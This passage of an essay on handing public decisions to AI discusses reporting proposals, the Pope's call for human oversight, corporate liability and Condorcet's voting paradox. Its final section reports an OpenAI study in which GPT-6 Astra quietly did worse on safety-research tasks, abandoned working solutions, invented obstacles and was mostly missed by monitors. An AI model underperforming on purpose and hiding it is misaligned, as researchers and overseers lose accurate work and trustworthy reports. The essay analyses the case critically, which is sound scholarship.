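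The safety organisation Apollo Research makes a more modest proposal. It wants companies to report to government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would let government see a gradual handover happening, though they would not stop it.

### Who answers, and what counts as better

On 30 October Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Catholic World News, in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), reports that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. Weizenbaum had made a related point about responsibility. The Pope also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to apply them.

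The Pope's rule divides decisions differently from the distinction between tasks and governing. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. Choosing a target is a task, and a government could legitimately vote to let such weapons do it, but the Pope would keep that decision under human oversight.

One answer to the worry about responsibility is that the law can hold a company liable for what its system does. Waymo issued two safety recalls in November, and nobody suggested holding the cars responsible for the faults. This approach works as long as a court or regulator can penalize the company and the company can change the system. Neither would be possible if the AI ran the courts, or if society could not manage for a week without it.

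The remaining objection concerns the word "better" in the first premise. An injury crash is a fairly clear failure for a car, but people want different things from public spending. As with bail, knowing the likely outcomes does not determine how to weigh them. An advocate of handover may reply that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, but even perfect knowledge of that may not settle which choice is better. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three uses for a budget surplus.

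| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| B | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| C | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Schools |

Groups A and C prefer hospitals to schools, A and B prefer schools to tax cuts, and B and C prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI picks, two thirds of the voters would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and making the AI more intelligent does not remove it. An AI that claimed to follow the public's wishes would have to adopt some rule for combining them, and that rule would determine the result.

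Elections have the same defect, so this does not prove that they produce better budgets. But the losers of an election can campaign, find allies and try again in a few years. If that is why they accept the result, an AI that estimates their wishes more accurately would not be a substitute.

### A model that did worse without saying so

Alexander's case for handover depends on people first satisfying themselves that the AI is aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and on 4 November OpenAI published evidence that it can be hard even with present systems. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) concerns GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI's staff used in their own research. The staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

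OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10 per cent in the safety version, a drop of more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research looks bad out of context because researchers may teach a model to evade monitors so that they can learn to catch it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, but the model instead handed in worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and the association does not establish whether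 the doubts produced the poor work.

All this can be described as calculation. Turing's clerk could work through the model's arithmetic and arrive at the same bad code. A defender of continuity could add that training often leaves unintended links, such as the one between soil moisture and rain in ECMWF's weather model, and that this is another such fault.

The comparison is reasonable as far as the mechanism goes, but it leaves out what the fault depended on. A broken calculator may get 47 times 36 wrong, but not because the bottles hold gin instead of medicine. GPT-6 Astra's performance varied with the purpose of the work, which a person exercising judgement would consider. Whether or not anything in the model deserves to be called judgement, OpenAI's researchers got work that served their aim less well, and they were not told. Forecasters could at least see the spurious rain on the map,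 but someone who saw only the safety results would have taken 10 per cent for the limit of the model's ability.

This makes "demonstrably better" harder to establish than the argument from lives saved assumes. Tests can measure how well an AI decides during testing, but if its performance also depends on what the work appears to be for, it may do worse on the job. Keeping a person formally in charge does not solve this, because that person still has to notice when the work is worse than it could have been.
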